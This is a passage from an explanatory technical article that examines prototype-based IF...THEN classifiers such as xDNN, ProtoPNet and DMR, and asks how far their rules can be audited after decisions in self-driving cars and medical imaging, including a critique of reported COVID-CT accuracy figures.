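# Prototype-based IF...THEN rules for high-stakes decisions in autonomous vehicles and healthcare

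## Prototypes, rules and what an audit has to establish

A prototype-based IF...THEN rule classifies a new case by how similar it is to stored examples. It has the form "IF this image is similar to example A OR example B THEN class C", and the examples are usually pictures or records that a person can look up. Plamen Angelov and Eduardo Soares of Lancaster University are among the main advocates of these rules. In *Towards Explainable Deep Neural Networks (xDNN)* (2020), they present a classifier made of such rules and name autonomous cars, medicine and the courts as fields where people need the reasons for a decision. They give the example of a car that has been in an accident.

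*2.8 Explainability*, Omeiza and Kunze's practical guidance for the car industry, defines accountability as the ability to determine whether a decision complied with the relevant standards, and to hold someone responsible if it did not. It calls for an account of what the car detected, planned and did. It also cites a recommendation by Britain's National Physical Laboratory that investigators should be able to interrogate automated decisions after an incident, with the key data stored from before, during and after it. For example, a car under automated control, whose software adjusts its driving to the type of scene, might change lane shortly before a collision. If an ordinary neural network had classified the scene, the investigator would recover a camera frame, a label and many millions of numbers in between. A prototype rule would add the stored road scene that decided the label, and a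 score for how closely the frame matched it. If the frame shows a rainy night and the stored scene is a tunnel, the investigator has a definite fault to investigate. That fault may still not be the cause of the crash, because localisation, planning and control also lie between the camera and the steering, and a rule about scene types explains none of them.

Suppose software labels a chest scan as clear, but the patient later turns out to be ill. Bektaş and Gönen (2025), in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, note that clinicians often recall typical cases when they make a judgement. They see a benefit in using real patients as prototypes because the hospital can then retrieve their records. A reviewer of the missed scan could open the healthy case that the software matched it to. The two scans might share little beyond the scanner's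 contrast settings, or the "healthy" patient might also have fallen ill and the stored label been wrong from the start. With only the output "clear", the reviewer could not tell which of these faults had occurred.

### What the rule is made of

A prototype is a stored example, or a point computed from several examples, that represents a group of similar cases. In xDNN, the prototypes are real training images taken from where the training data are densest. Angelov and Soares note that elsewhere a prototype can be a weighted average of several observations, which may not be close to any real case or even be possible. The difference matters to an auditor because an average patient has no medical record to check. Bektaş and Gönen would accept such synthetic prototypes as long as a person can still interpret them, for instance a set of laboratory values within plausible ranges.

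A prototype-based system compares a new case with a prototype in a feature space, where each case is represented by a list of numbers, often produced by a neural network. For xDNN, Angelov and Soares pass each image through VGG-16, an existing image-recognition network, and take 4,096 numbers from one of its later layers. Two images are close in this space when their lists nearly agree. It is harder to tell what the images have in common, because nobody assigned a meaning to the individual numbers. Two road scenes may be close because it is raining in both, or because the same strip of bonnet shows at the bottom of the frame.

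Similarity is a score that falls as the distance between two cases grows. xDNN computes it as

S = 1 / (1 + d²/σ²),

where d is the distance between the new case and the prototype, and σ² measures how widely the data spread. Identical cases score 1. At a distance equal to σ the score is 0.5, and at twice that distance it is 0.2. It is tempting to read a score of 0.9 as a 90 per cent chance that the label is right, but the formula measures only closeness, and the scores for competing classes need not add up to one.

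The rule treats this score as a fuzzy membership. In ordinary logic a condition either holds or fails, but in fuzzy logic it can hold to a degree, so a road at dusk may count as a daylight scene to degree 0.6 and as a night scene to degree 0.5. The OR in an xDNN rule takes the highest degree among its prototypes. If a frame scores 0.8 against one daylight prototype and 0.3 against another, the daylight rule holds to degree 0.8. The software then outputs the class whose rule holds to the highest degree. A single prototype therefore determines each decision, however many images the printed rule shows. The software also always chooses a class, even if the best score is 0.1 and the scene resembles none of the stored prototypes.

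Advocates of prototype rules call them interpretable by design, meaning that the explanation is part of the computation that produces the decision. The usual alternative is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure produces afterwards and the model itself does not use. A common example is a heat map marking the image regions that most influenced the output. Angelov and Soares object that post-hoc methods only approximate the model's reasoning, and that it is easy to create several convincing but conflicting explanations of one decision. Bektaş and Gönen criticize LIME and SHAP, two widely used post-hoc tools, on similar grounds. They share the view, best known from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, that high-stakes decisions call for inherently interpretable models.

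A system that uses prototypes can fall on either side of this line. *ProtoX*, a method for software agents that learn by trial and error, sorts the behaviour of an already trained black-box agent into scenarios and represents each by a typical state. Its abstract describes it as a post-hoc explainer, so the agent would act the same way without the prototypes.

### Origins and three families

These rules combine two older traditions: case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem by retrieving similar old ones, and fuzzy rule systems, which supply the IF...THEN form with conditions that can be true to a degree. Angelov and Gu (2018), in *Deep rule-based classifier with human-level performance and characteristics*, used both in an image classifier that finds its prototypes in one pass through the data and can start work from the first image of each class. xDNN followed as a preprint in 2019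 and a journal paper in 2020. Ford has since funded work on xDNN for driving scenes, and Lancaster University, on its *XAI* page about that project, calls auditable methods crucial for safe systems and for compliance with regulations.

Other groups arrived at prototypes through neural networks, and their systems differ in what they compare. xDNN compares whole images, converting each into one list of numbers and presenting another whole image as the explanation. This is easy to grasp, but it does not show the reader which part of the image made the match. That is a limitation for a scan with a small lesion in otherwise normal tissue, because most of the image resembles a healthy one.

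Part-prototype networks compare patches of an image with learned prototypes. *This Looks Like That*, by Chen, Li and colleagues (2018, formally published in 2019), introduced the best known of these networks, ProtoPNet. An earlier network by Li and others used whole-image prototypes and needed a decoder to draw a picture of each one, but the pictures were not realistic for natural photographs. ProtoPNet has no decoder. It turns an image into a seven-by-seven grid of cells, each described by a list of numbers, measures the distance from every cell to every prototype, and keeps the best match for each prototype. During training, the software replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training image of the same class, so there is always a real picture to show. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) describes how the distances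 also yield a heat map of where in the image the match lies.

Chen and colleagues demonstrated the method on 200 species of birds with ten prototypes each. In their example, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 against a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow. ProtoPNet uses a different formula from xDNN, and its scores can exceed 1. The network then multiplies all the scores by weights and adds them up for each class. This is no longer strictly an IF...OR...THEN rule, since many weak resemblances can together outweigh a strong one, and an auditor has to read the weights along with the pictures. Chen and colleagues were motivated partly by the work of radiologists, who compare a suspected tumour with typical tumour images. Medical researchers quickly took up the idea, and *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis*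 (2021), a review, lists an application to Alzheimer's disease and two variants for COVID-19 and pneumonia in chest X-rays.

Kenny, Tucker and Shah proposed prototype-wrapper networks in *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes* (2023). These networks adapt an existing policy, the software that turns a situation into an action such as braking or steering. Most of such a policy is an encoder, which condenses the situation into a list of numbers, and a short final step converts that list into an action. The wrapper keeps the encoder but makes the final step depend on how similar the list is to those of example situations. In the original method, people pick these examples by hand. Vamshi and Yang consider this laborious and hard to reproduce, and in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) they propose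 automatically selecting one real example per class of action.

Kenny and colleagues call their wrapper network interpretable by design because it has to use the prototypes to reach a decision, while Vamshi and Yang call the same network post-hoc. Each label fits part of it. The last step is interpretable by design, since the prototypes help compute the action, but the encoder was fully trained before anyone chose a prototype and remains a black box. xDNN has the same division, with VGG-16 as the encoder. ProtoPNet trains its features and prototypes together, which shapes the features to suit the comparison but doesn't make them readable. In all three families, a person can follow the reasoning only from the feature space onwards.

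Kenny and Shah have since moved from example situations to named concepts. Their concept-wrapper network, published in *Nature* in September 2026, describes a car's decisions in phrases such as "close to cyclist" (Zewe, 2026, *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*).

### Four questions for an audit

"Auditable" is a vague word, and Omeiza and Kunze find existing regulations on explaining automated decisions too general to specify what a car must provide. It helps to break the word into four questions, because a system may do well on one and badly on another.

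An audit has to establish whether the rule produced the decision, a property called faithfulness. Chen and colleagues claim it for ProtoPNet because the network uses its explanations during classification. The claim is strong with respect to the arithmetic, but a person sees a picture while the software compares lists of numbers, and the picture may not match the numbers. In xDNN, for instance, the stored list changes as new training images join a prototype's group, while the displayed picture stays the same. For the car, an audit also has to establish whether the scene label influenced the lane change.

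Whether a person can read the rules depends partly on how many prototypes they contain. The xDNN rules for COVID-19 scans use 33 prototypes for infected patients and 30 for the others, which a radiologist could look through in an afternoon. ProtoPNet's bird classifier has 2,000. Reviewing one xDNN decision requires only the winning prototype and perhaps the runner-up from another class, but approving the whole model in advance requires going through them all. The reader also has to see how a case resembles a prototype. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* adds explanations to ProtoPNet's prototypes, which suggests that the pictures alone do not always make the resemblance clear.

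An audit has to establish whether a person can tell from an explanation that the decision is wrong. Even a faithful, readable explanation can fail this test. A doctor who sees two similar scans side by side may feel reassured whether or not the label is correct. Some faults are also invisible in the images. *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* reports that noise and JPEG compression artifacts can corrupt ProtoPNet's similarity scores. Only experiments with people can establish whether they recognize wrong decisions. Kenny and colleagues ran an experiment with people and report that their prototypes improved task performance and trust calibration, which is how well people's reliance on a system matches its reliability.

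Faults appear easier to correct in prototype rules than in a network whose knowledge is spread over millions of weights. Angelov and Soares stress that xDNN's prototypes are independent of one another, so an engineer can add one without disturbing the rest or retraining the whole model. Decisions may still change, because the highest score wins and the new prototype will take over every case that is more similar to it than to any other, including some that the software used to get right. An engineer who repairs the rule behind the missed scan therefore has to test it again on other patients. If the feature network places healthy and diseased scans almost on top of each other, adding prototypes is unlikely to separate them, and the repair has to start with the network.

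Accuracy has to be checked separately, because a faithful, readable and correctable rule may still be wrong too often to use, and a black-box model may have a lower error rate. Bektaş and Gönen, who argue strongly for interpretability, also require rigorous validation, ideally on data from outside the institution that built the model. They warn that a sepsis detector trained at one hospital might not work at another with different patients. The investigator of the lane change wants to know why one decision was made, while the regulator who has to license the next thousand cars also needs to know how often such decisions are wrong.

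## How the rules are learned and how they decide

xDNN learns its rules in a single pass through the training images, one class at a time. It has no weights to adjust by repeated trial and correction, so training is quick. Angelov and Soares report 4.32 seconds on iROADS, a set of 4,656 road scenes in seven classes, against 836 seconds for VGG-16. The arithmetic is simple enough to check by hand, and it is worth checking, because several of its consequences are invisible to someone who sees only the finished rule.

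### From an image to a point

The 4,096 numbers for each image come from the first fully connected layer of VGG-16, whose weights were set by earlier training on everyday photographs. xDNN standardizes each number by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, then rescales it so that the smallest value among the images becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. If both steps are applied to each feature over the same images, the standardizing has no effect, because the rescaling cancels any earlier shift or stretch. If one image has an extreme value, the rescaling can squeeze all the other values into a narrow band, and values from later images can fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

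This complicates continuous learning, which Angelov and Soares count among the advantages of xDNN, because the smallest and largest values are final only once every image has arrived. If a new image extends the range, the software can either keep the old limits or recompute every stored prototype. An auditor needs to know which it does.

The choice of network also affects how well the prototypes represent each class. In *Explainable prototype-based image classification using adaptive feature extractors in medical images*, Vasconcellos, Tavora and colleagues (2025) note that training a network for classification tends to gather all images of a class around one point. A prototype classifier needs several separate groups within a class, or its prototypes will not cover the variety of real cases. They also take features from an earlier layer than xDNN does, because the fully connected layers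 may discard information.

### How an image becomes a prototype

For every class, xDNN computes the average of the feature lists and their variance, a measure of how widely the class spreads around that average. It then gives each image a density,

D = 1 / (1 + ‖x − μ‖²/σ²),

where x is the image's list of numbers, μ is the class average and σ² is the variance. An image exactly at the average has density 1, and the value falls towards 0 further out. The name is a little misleading. One would expect density to be high wherever many images lie close together, but this formula has a single peak, at the class average, and takes no account of how many neighbours an image has.

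The first image of a class becomes a prototype. Each later image becomes one if its density is at least as high as the highest density among the existing prototypes of that class, or at least as low as the lowest. The second image always becomes a prototype too, because the highest and lowest densities are the same when there is only one prototype.

The first half of the test picks images closer to the class average than any prototype so far, which fits Angelov and Soares' description of prototypes as the most representative images. The second half picks images further from the average than any prototype so far. These unusual images are worth keeping because a rule for "brake" that covered only ordinary braking scenes would be dangerous. But a reviewer can't assume that a prototype shows a typical case. It may be the most unusual scan in the training set, or a mislabelled one, since mislabelled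 images are quite likely to lie far from the average of their assigned class.

The test can also miss a group of cases. Suppose the "brake" class has one prototype near its average and another far from it, taken from a scene in heavy fog. A frame of a child stepping into the road may lie moderately far from the average in a different direction. Its density then falls between those of the two prototypes, so it does not become a prototype, even if no existing prototype resembles it. xDNN assigns it to the nearest existing prototype instead.

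A limit on distance would help here, and Angelov and Soares define one. They call two feature lists similar if the angle between them is less than 30 degrees, which means a distance of less than √(2 − 2 cos 30°), or about 0.52, when the lists are scaled to length one. They give each prototype a radius based on this value and describe images that pass the density test as lying outside the prototypes' area of influence. However, the test as printed doesn't include the distance to any prototype. Vasconcellos and colleagues describe the 30-degree distance as an auxiliary criterion for classification.

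xDNN also has a "typicality" layer, which is supposed to turn the densities into a probability distribution. Neither the printed learning procedure nor the decision uses it. The formula divides by the integral of the density over the whole feature space, and with two or more features that integral is infinite, so some other form of the density would be needed to obtain probabilities.

### Does the order of the images matter?

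The test compares each image with the prototypes found so far, so the result can depend on the order in which the images arrive. For example, suppose three images each have a single feature, with values 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, and an average of 0.47.

If the images arrive in that order, 0.2 and 0.3 become prototypes automatically. The image at 0.9 is further from the average than either, so it becomes the third. If 0.3 and 0.9 arrive first instead, they become the prototypes automatically. The image at 0.2 is then further from the average than 0.3 but closer than 0.9, so it fails both halves of the test and joins the group around 0.3, leaving two prototypes instead of three.

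An auditor may therefore be unable to reproduce the rules from the training images alone. The manufacturer also has to keep the order in which the software read the images. It would be sensible to train the model several times on shuffled data and check whether the prototypes and, more importantly, the decisions stay the same.

A second version of the method avoids the problem. Vasconcellos and colleagues call it xDNN Offline and the version described so far xDNN Evolving. The offline version processes all the images of a class before it chooses any prototype. It starts a list with the image of highest density, then repeatedly adds the remaining image nearest to the one just added until every image is listed. Images whose density exceeds that of both their neighbours in the list become candidate prototypes, and every other image joins its nearest candidate. Where several groups lie close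 together, the software keeps the most representative and reassigns the members of the others, repeating this until the remaining centres are far enough apart. The order in which images arrive no longer matters, except in ties, but a new image can't simply be added at the end. Someone who wants a reproducible model for a hospital might well accept that limitation.

### What happens to the other images

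An image that does not become a prototype joins the data cloud of the nearest prototype, and xDNN updates that prototype's feature list. A running average is the natural way to do this. If the cloud already has n images, the old list should get the weight n/(n + 1) and the new image's list the weight 1/(n + 1), so that the weights sum to 1.

In the formula that Angelov and Soares print, the weights on the old prototype and the new image are both n/(n + 1), where n is the number of images already in the cloud. This matches a running average when n is one, since both weights are one half, but when n is nine, both are 0.9 and their sum is 1.8. Suppose a prototype at (0.5, 0.4) has nine images in its cloud and the tenth image is identical to the prototype. A running average would leave the prototype in place, but the printed formula would move it to (0.9, 0.72). With a variance of 0.05, the image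 displayed for the prototype would then score only 0.16 against it.

This looks like a misprint, since the formula for the class average a few lines earlier has the correct weights. But the same update appears in Angelov and Soares' 2019 preprint and in their later paper on a decision-tree version, so a programmer working from any of the three would reproduce the error. The papers don't show which update produced the published results. Lancaster University's project page, *eXplainable Deep Neural Networks (xDNN)*, links to a Python implementation. An auditor should take the update from the version of the code in use rather than from the equations.

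Even with the correct average, a prototype drifts away from its displayed image. For example, if a cloud contains only the image at (0.5, 0.4) and then adds another at (0.7, 0.4), its prototype moves from (0.5, 0.4) to (0.6, 0.4). The displayed image now has a similarity of 0.83 to its prototype, whereas a new frame at (0.6, 0.4) scores the maximum of 1 without being identical to any stored image. The gap may grow as the cloud does. It is easy to measure by computing the similarity between each displayed image and its current prototype. The software can also easily remove it after training by moving each prototype onto the nearest real image, much as ProtoPNet does with its patches.

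### MegaClouds

A class can have dozens of prototypes, which makes its rule long. xDNN therefore merges neighbouring data clouds of the same class into MegaClouds, and the rule takes the form "IF the image is similar to MegaCloud 1 OR MegaCloud 2 THEN class C". On iROADS, Angelov and Soares report 27 MegaClouds, about four per class, and contrast them with the 521 prototypes of Angelov and Gu's earlier rule-based classifier. On Caltech-256, a collection of everyday objects in 257 categories, they report 721 MegaClouds.

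These numbers understate the model's size. The method has a formula for similarity to a prototype but no separate one for similarity to a MegaCloud. Presumably, an image is as similar to a MegaCloud as it is to the closest prototype inside it. If so, merging changes no decision, because the highest score in the class stays the same. But all the prototypes remain, and any of them can decide a case. A person checking the model therefore has to look inside the MegaClouds, and a fair comparison would be between the 521 prototypes and the number of xDNN prototypes before merging.

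The paper also does not define when two clouds count as neighbours. In a drawing with two features, each cloud touches a few others, but with 4,096 features and only a few hundred prototypes, practically every cloud touches every other. Merging all adjacent clouds would therefore leave one MegaCloud per class, or seven for iROADS. iROADS has 27, so the software must use a narrower definition.

### The decision

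Prototypes of different classes interact only when the software compares their similarity scores to classify a new image. In a simplified example with two features instead of 4,096, a car has to choose between "brake" and "maintain speed". The "brake" class has prototypes at (0.2, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.8), and "maintain speed" has one at (0.5, 0.4). The variance σ² is 0.05 throughout, so a prototype at distance d from a new frame scores 1 / (1 + d²/0.05). The table gives the scores for two new frames, one in the middle of the stored cases and one far from all of them.

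| Prototype | Squared distance from (0.45, 0.5) | Similarity | Squared distance from (3, 3) | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake, at (0.2, 0.3) | 0.1025 | 0.33 | 15.13 | 0.0033 |
| Brake, at (0.7, 0.8) | 0.1525 | 0.25 | 10.13 | 0.0049 |
| Maintain, at (0.5, 0.4) | 0.0125 | 0.80 | 13.01 | 0.0038 |

For the frame at (0.45, 0.5), the "brake" rule holds to degree 0.33, the higher of its two scores, and the "maintain" rule holds to degree 0.80, so the car maintains its speed.

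The rule "IF this frame is similar to example A OR example B THEN brake" makes the car brake only when the frame is more similar to A or B than to any prototype of any other class. The wording omits that comparison, so it suggests that resembling A is enough. If engineers removed the "maintain" prototype, the same frame with the same score of 0.33 would make the car brake. A reader therefore needs to know the "maintain" rule to tell what the "brake" rule does. An investigator who wants to know why a car failed to brake should ask for the most similar prototype and its score for both rules, because the fault could lie in a missing "brake" example or in a "maintain" example that covers too much.

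When all prototypes share one variance, the prototype with the highest similarity is the nearest one, so the variance affects the scores but not the decision. If each class or prototype has its own variance, it can also affect the decision. For example, if the "maintain" images are nearly alike, with a variance of 0.005, while the variance of "brake" stays at 0.05, the "maintain" score for the same frame falls from 0.80 to 0.29. "Brake" then wins with 0.33, although its nearest prototype is almost three times as far away.

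The published versions give different formulas for similarity. In the journal paper, Angelov and Soares use a squared distance and a variance with no prototype index. Since they compute everything in training class by class, the variance could be that of one class or of all the data. In the preprint, they use an unsquared distance and a separate variance for each prototype. With an unsquared distance, the winning score in the example would be 0.31 instead of 0.80. A similarity score therefore can't be interpreted without its exact formula, and a safety limit tuned for one version can't be used with another.

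### Why the software needs a minimum similarity

The frame at (3, 3) is far outside the training data, which lies between 0 and 1 on each feature after rescaling. It might come from a broken camera or from a kind of road that nobody filmed. xDNN still labels it "brake", by a score of 0.0049 to 0.0038. The printed explanation would be the usual picture of the "brake" prototype at (0.7, 0.8). Without the score beside it, this explanation would look the same as one for a sound decision.

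Even when every prototype is far from the input, the car brakes if a braking prototype is slightly closer than the others. That mistake may seem harmless, but in a clinic the same calculation could label a scan of the wrong body part "healthy".

Converting the scores into percentages makes the problem worse. Vasconcellos and colleagues compute a confidence score from the distance to the closest prototype of each class, using the softmax function, which turns numbers into shares that add up to one. In the example, this gives "maintain" a confidence of 55 per cent for the ordinary frame and "brake" a confidence of 60 per cent for the remote one. The software would appear more certain about the remote frame, even though that frame is far from every prototype, because the shares reflect only the difference between the two distances and not their size.

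The remedy is to set a minimum similarity score. If the best score is below it, the software gives no label and hands the case to a doctor, a driver or a cautious fallback such as slowing down. With a minimum of 0.5, the software would label the frame at (0.45, 0.5) and reject the one at (3, 3). With a minimum of 0.9, it would reject both, because a score of 0.9 requires a distance of at most a third of σ. Engineers have to choose the minimum using images that the model was not trained on, including some that it should reject. They also have to count how many correct labels are lost, because a car that hands over control every few minutes is not very useful and may be unsafe.

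*Detecting and Learning from Unknown*, by Angelov and Soares, presents xClass, a later method for handling unfamiliar cases. According to Lancaster University, it extends xDNN with novelty detection based on density and the "m-sigma" rule, under which a case counts as new if it lies more than a chosen number of standard deviations from what is usual. xClass can also create new classes by itself, and Angelov and Soares tested it on iROADS and other data, starting with a single class. A car or a clinic needs the detection, but a class created by the software is more doubtful there, since somebody has to decide what it means and what the car should do about it.

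If the feature network places an unfamiliar scene right next to a familiar one, the similarity score will be high and the software will return a decision, whatever minimum similarity is set.

### The decision-tree version

*Towards Deep Machine Reasoning* (Angelov and Soares, 2020) introduces DMR, a method designed for data with many classes of very unequal size. DMR keeps the VGG-16 features and the density test but no longer chooses the winner by comparing all classes at once.

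DMR ranks its prototypes by their error in training and arranges them in overlapping pairs: the best with the second best, the second with the third, and so on. For a new image, it takes the higher similarity in each pair. It starts with the top two pairs. If their scores reach 0.9, it chooses the winner from them; otherwise, it moves down the list.

The most similar prototype may not win in DMR, because DMR searches the prototypes in ranked order and can stop before reaching it. For example, an image might score 0.91 against a highly ranked prototype of one class and 0.99 against a low-ranked prototype of another. xDNN would choose the second class, but DMR could stop at the first prototype and choose its class. An explanation of that decision has to include the ranking and the point at which the search stopped, as well as the image's similarity to the winning prototype, because the image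 is more similar to another prototype.

Angelov and Soares describe the 0.9 check ambiguously. Their text requires the winner to exceed the limit, but their formula requires the lower of the two pair scores to reach it. If an image scores 0.95 against the top-ranked prototype and 0.5 against all others, that prototype wins at once under the text. Under the formula, the first pair fails the check, and the top-ranked prototype does not appear in any later pair. They also do not specify what happens when nothing in the list reaches 0.9, as with the frame that scored 0.80 above. The obvious choice would be to give no answer, and DMR would then have the minimum similarity that xDNN lacks.

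The other change is that DMR generates extra training data for small classes. It picks two neighbouring cases close to a prototype, adds random noise to both and creates a new case somewhere between them, repeating this until the classes have equal numbers of prototypes. The original pair lies within 0.3 standard deviations of the prototype, but the noise has a standard deviation of one, so the new case can land well outside that range. The new case is a list of numbers that doesn't correspond to any real photograph or patient. If it becomes a prototype, the rule contains an example that nobody can look up. This will happen mostly in the rare classes, where a doctor would most like to see a real case.

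It is unclear how much accuracy DMR gains over xDNN. On Caltech-256, Angelov and Soares report 77.54 per cent for DMR and 75.41 for xDNN. On Caltech-101, a similar but smaller collection, they report 94.31 per cent for DMR and 90.62 for xDNN, but their journal paper on xDNN gives the same 94.31 per cent for xDNN. The two papers divide the images differently into training and test sets, so some variation is expected, but the Caltech-101 figures can't establish that the tree is better.

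### Better features

VGG-16 dates from 2014, and much larger networks are now available. IDEAL, which Angelov published with Kangin and Zhang in 2025, applies the prototype approach to foundation models, which are networks trained on very large datasets for use in many tasks. In *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules*, Vasilakakis and Iakovidis (2026) credit IDEAL with formalizing interpretable classification on the unchanged features of such models.

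IDEAL selects prototypes, computes the distance from a new image to each one, and passes the distances to a final function that assigns the label. xDNN fits this scheme, with a final function that picks the nearest prototype. The main design choice in IDEAL is to leave the foundation model unchanged. Adjusting a network to each new task can make it worse at earlier ones, and in part-prototype networks it can lead to misleading explanations.

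Unchanged features help with audits because all existing distances stay the same when engineers add a prototype. However, the foundation model is even harder to inspect than VGG-16.

Vasconcellos and colleagues take the opposite course and retrain the network to suit the prototypes. For each training image x they find the nearest prototype y of the correct class and the nearest prototype z of any other class, and they adjust the network to reduce

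(1 − α) · E(x, y) + α / (E(x, z) + ε),

where E is the mean squared difference between two feature lists, α sets the balance between the two terms, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The first term pulls the image towards the right prototype and the second pushes it away from the wrong one. After each round of retraining, the software has to look for the prototypes again, because all the points have moved. In one of their tests this reduced the number of prototypes by 98 per cent. A model with 43 prototypes is much easier to review than one with thousands, but every retraining produces a new feature space, and an audit of the old prototypes does not carry over to it.

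### Rules in words

Vasilakakis and Iakovidis worked on images from inside the gut, which doctors check for polyps, ulcers and inflammation. Like IDEAL, their method uses an unchanged foundation model, but it replaces the similarity scores with the words Low, Medium and High.

The model divides an image into a 14 by 14 grid of patches and describes each of the 196 patches with 384 numbers. For each class, normal and abnormal, the software sorts the training patches into groups and takes the centre of each group as a prototype. Vasilakakis and Iakovidis describe the method as using K-medoids, which chooses a real patch as the centre, but their experiments as using k-means, which computes an average. In either case, they display the real training patch nearest to the centre.

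They define similarity differently from xDNN. They divide a patch's distance to one prototype by the sum of its distances to all prototypes, and subtract the result from 1. In the car example, the remote frame at (3, 3) gets similarities of 0.64, 0.70 and 0.66 to the three prototypes, where xDNN gave less than 0.005 for each. A patch equally far from all the prototypes gets a moderate similarity to each, however far away it is, so this measure is unsuitable for detecting unfamiliar cases. The prototypes are also no longer independent, because adding one changes the similarity to all the others.

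The software then rescales the similarities to lie between 0 and 1. For each prototype separately, it sorts the values found in training into three groups, labelled Low, Medium and High, so the same score can be High for one prototype and Medium for another. Each label applies fully at the centre of its group and gradually less towards the edges.

To classify a patch, the software multiplies its similarity to each prototype by the degree to which the best-fitting word applies, then averages the products for each class and picks the class with the higher average. All the prototypes contribute, whereas in xDNN a single prototype determines the class. The multiplication is meant to give less weight to ambiguous cases, but it can also make a prototype contribute less when the patch is more similar to it. Suppose Medium is centred on 0.5 and High on 0.8, and each word stops applying at the centre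 of the next. A similarity of 0.5 then contributes 0.5, while a similarity of 0.65, halfway between the two centres, contributes only about 0.33.

One of the resulting rules classifies a patch as abnormal if its similarity to an abnormal prototype is High and its similarity to a normal prototype is Low. To keep such rules readable, Vasilakakis and Iakovidis retain only the strongest conditions for each class, following a guideline that people can handle seven conditions, give or take two. One set of training images yielded 35 rules, 17 for normal tissue and 18 for abnormal, each with at most six conditions.

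However, the short rules leave out part of the calculation. Vasilakakis and Iakovidis report that the rules reproduce the classifier's decisions exactly. They can do so because the scoring still uses the numerical evidence from all prototypes, including those missing from the printed conditions. Two patches can match the same words and receive different labels if the hidden numbers differ. As Vasilakakis and Iakovidis emphasize, adding prototypes makes the classifier more accurate without lengthening the rules. It also increases the part of the calculation that the reader does not see. A direct check would be to apply the rules using only the printed words and count how often they give the same label as the classifier.

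The rules also apply to patches, but the doctor wants a decision about the whole image, so the software labels an image abnormal if at least half of its 196 patches are classified as abnormal. If it classified every patch correctly, it would miss a small polyp that covers only ten patches. In one set of polyp images, however, it classified an average of 124 patches per image as abnormal. Its training may partly explain this, because for classification every patch of an abnormal image counts as abnormal, including the healthy tissue around the lesion. Vasilakakis and Iakovidis acknowledge that this may bias the abnormal prototypes towards the surrounding tissue. A rule that matches a patch to an "abnormal" example may therefore show the doctor healthy tissue from near a polyp.

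## Accuracy on medical images

Angelov and Soares tested how well xDNN recognized COVID-19 in COVID-CT, a public collection of chest CT images. xDNN labelled 88.6 per cent of its test images correctly, compared with 84.7 per cent for a black-box neural network that the makers of the collection had published as a baseline. The xDNN rules contained 63 prototypes, and Angelov and Soares suggest that doctors could use them in early diagnosis.

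xDNN missed fewer infections than the baseline, but a larger share of the cases it flagged were not infected. Its recall, the share of infected cases that the software flags, was 88.6 per cent, against 76.2 per cent for the baseline. Its precision, the share of flagged cases that are infected, was 89.7 per cent, against 97.0 per cent for the baseline.

### How many images were in the test?

Angelov and Soares do not state the size of the test set, but all of xDNN's scores are consistent with a test of 149 images, 79 of them positive, in which xDNN correctly identified 70 of the positives and produced 8 false positives. That would be about a fifth of the 746 images in one version of COVID-CT. This reconstruction is uncertain because Angelov and Soares describe a different procedure, with ten rounds that each test on a tenth of the images.

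If xDNN was tested on 149 images, it labelled 132 correctly (95 per cent confidence interval 82.5 to 92.8 per cent). The baseline's scores fit a smaller test, in which it labelled 61 of 72 images correctly (74.7 to 91.2 per cent). The 3.9-point gap is therefore compatible with anything from a lead of about 14 points for xDNN to a lead of about 6 for the baseline. Even this range is too narrow, because the calculation treats every image as independent and some images show the same patient.

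Angelov and Soares also compared xDNN with older methods, the best of which reached 83.9 per cent. Those scores are also consistent with a test set of 149 images, but apparently not the same images. The figures for three of the methods imply 91 positive images and those for a fourth imply 85, while xDNN's test set had 79. Some of xDNN's lead may therefore come from easier test images. Angelov and Soares also report that xDNN needed less training data, because it reached 84.56 per cent with 478 training images while the baseline reached 84.0 per cent with 537. That difference in accuracy is less than one image in a test set of 149.

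### What the mistakes mean for patients

If 1,000 people came to a hospital and 100 of them were infected, then at the rates in this test xDNN would miss 11 of the infected patients and the baseline would miss 24. xDNN would also wrongly flag about 103 of the 900 uninfected patients, compared with about 30 for the baseline. Missed patients may go to an ordinary ward and infect others, while wrongly flagged patients may be put in a ward full of infected people.

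The precision of 89.7 per cent does not carry over to this hospital. It comes from a test in which about half of the images were positive. With one infected patient in ten, fewer than half of xDNN's alarms would be correct, and about 72 per cent of the baseline's. (The baseline's figure is very rough, because it rests on a single false alarm among about 30 images.)

A hospital could also adjust the balance between missed infections and false alarms in either system. It could lower the level of suspicion at which the baseline flags a scan, or have xDNN choose "non-COVID" only when that rule scores clearly higher than the COVID rule. Comparing the systems at one setting each does not show which would miss fewer infections at the same number of false alarms.

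*COVID-CT-Dataset* (2020) reports 89 per cent accuracy for a later, improved version of its network, tested on scans that hospitals had donated. The test images differ again, so this does not prove that the network had overtaken xDNN, but it leaves little reason to think that prototypes had an advantage in accuracy.

### Images from journal articles

According to *Radiologist-Level COVID-19 Detection Using CT Scans with Detail-Oriented Capsule Networks* (2020), which tested another network on the same collection, the makers of COVID-CT took the images from papers about COVID-19 on preprint servers and in journals such as *The Lancet* and *JAMA*. They used the figure captions to label the images, which range from 153 to 1,853 pixels in height.

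Images taken from published articles don't represent a hospital's patients well. Authors tend to choose a figure because it shows the disease clearly, while hospitals also see mild and ambiguous cases. Many authors and publishers also handled the images, and they may have cropped, resized and compressed them in different ways. If COVID and non-COVID images tended to come from different kinds of article, software could partly tell them apart by these differences in processing. There is no evidence that xDNN did so. Researchers could test for it by checking whether the winning prototypes match new images in resolution and contrast more often than in signs of disease.

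On the collection's page at Grand Challenge, a site for medical imaging competitions, its makers acknowledge concerns about its usability and reply that a senior radiologist in Wuhan had confirmed its utility. According to VentureBeat's *Researchers release data set of CT scans from coronavirus patients*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the American College of Radiology recommended against using CT scans to diagnose COVID-19 at all.

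### The São Paulo scans

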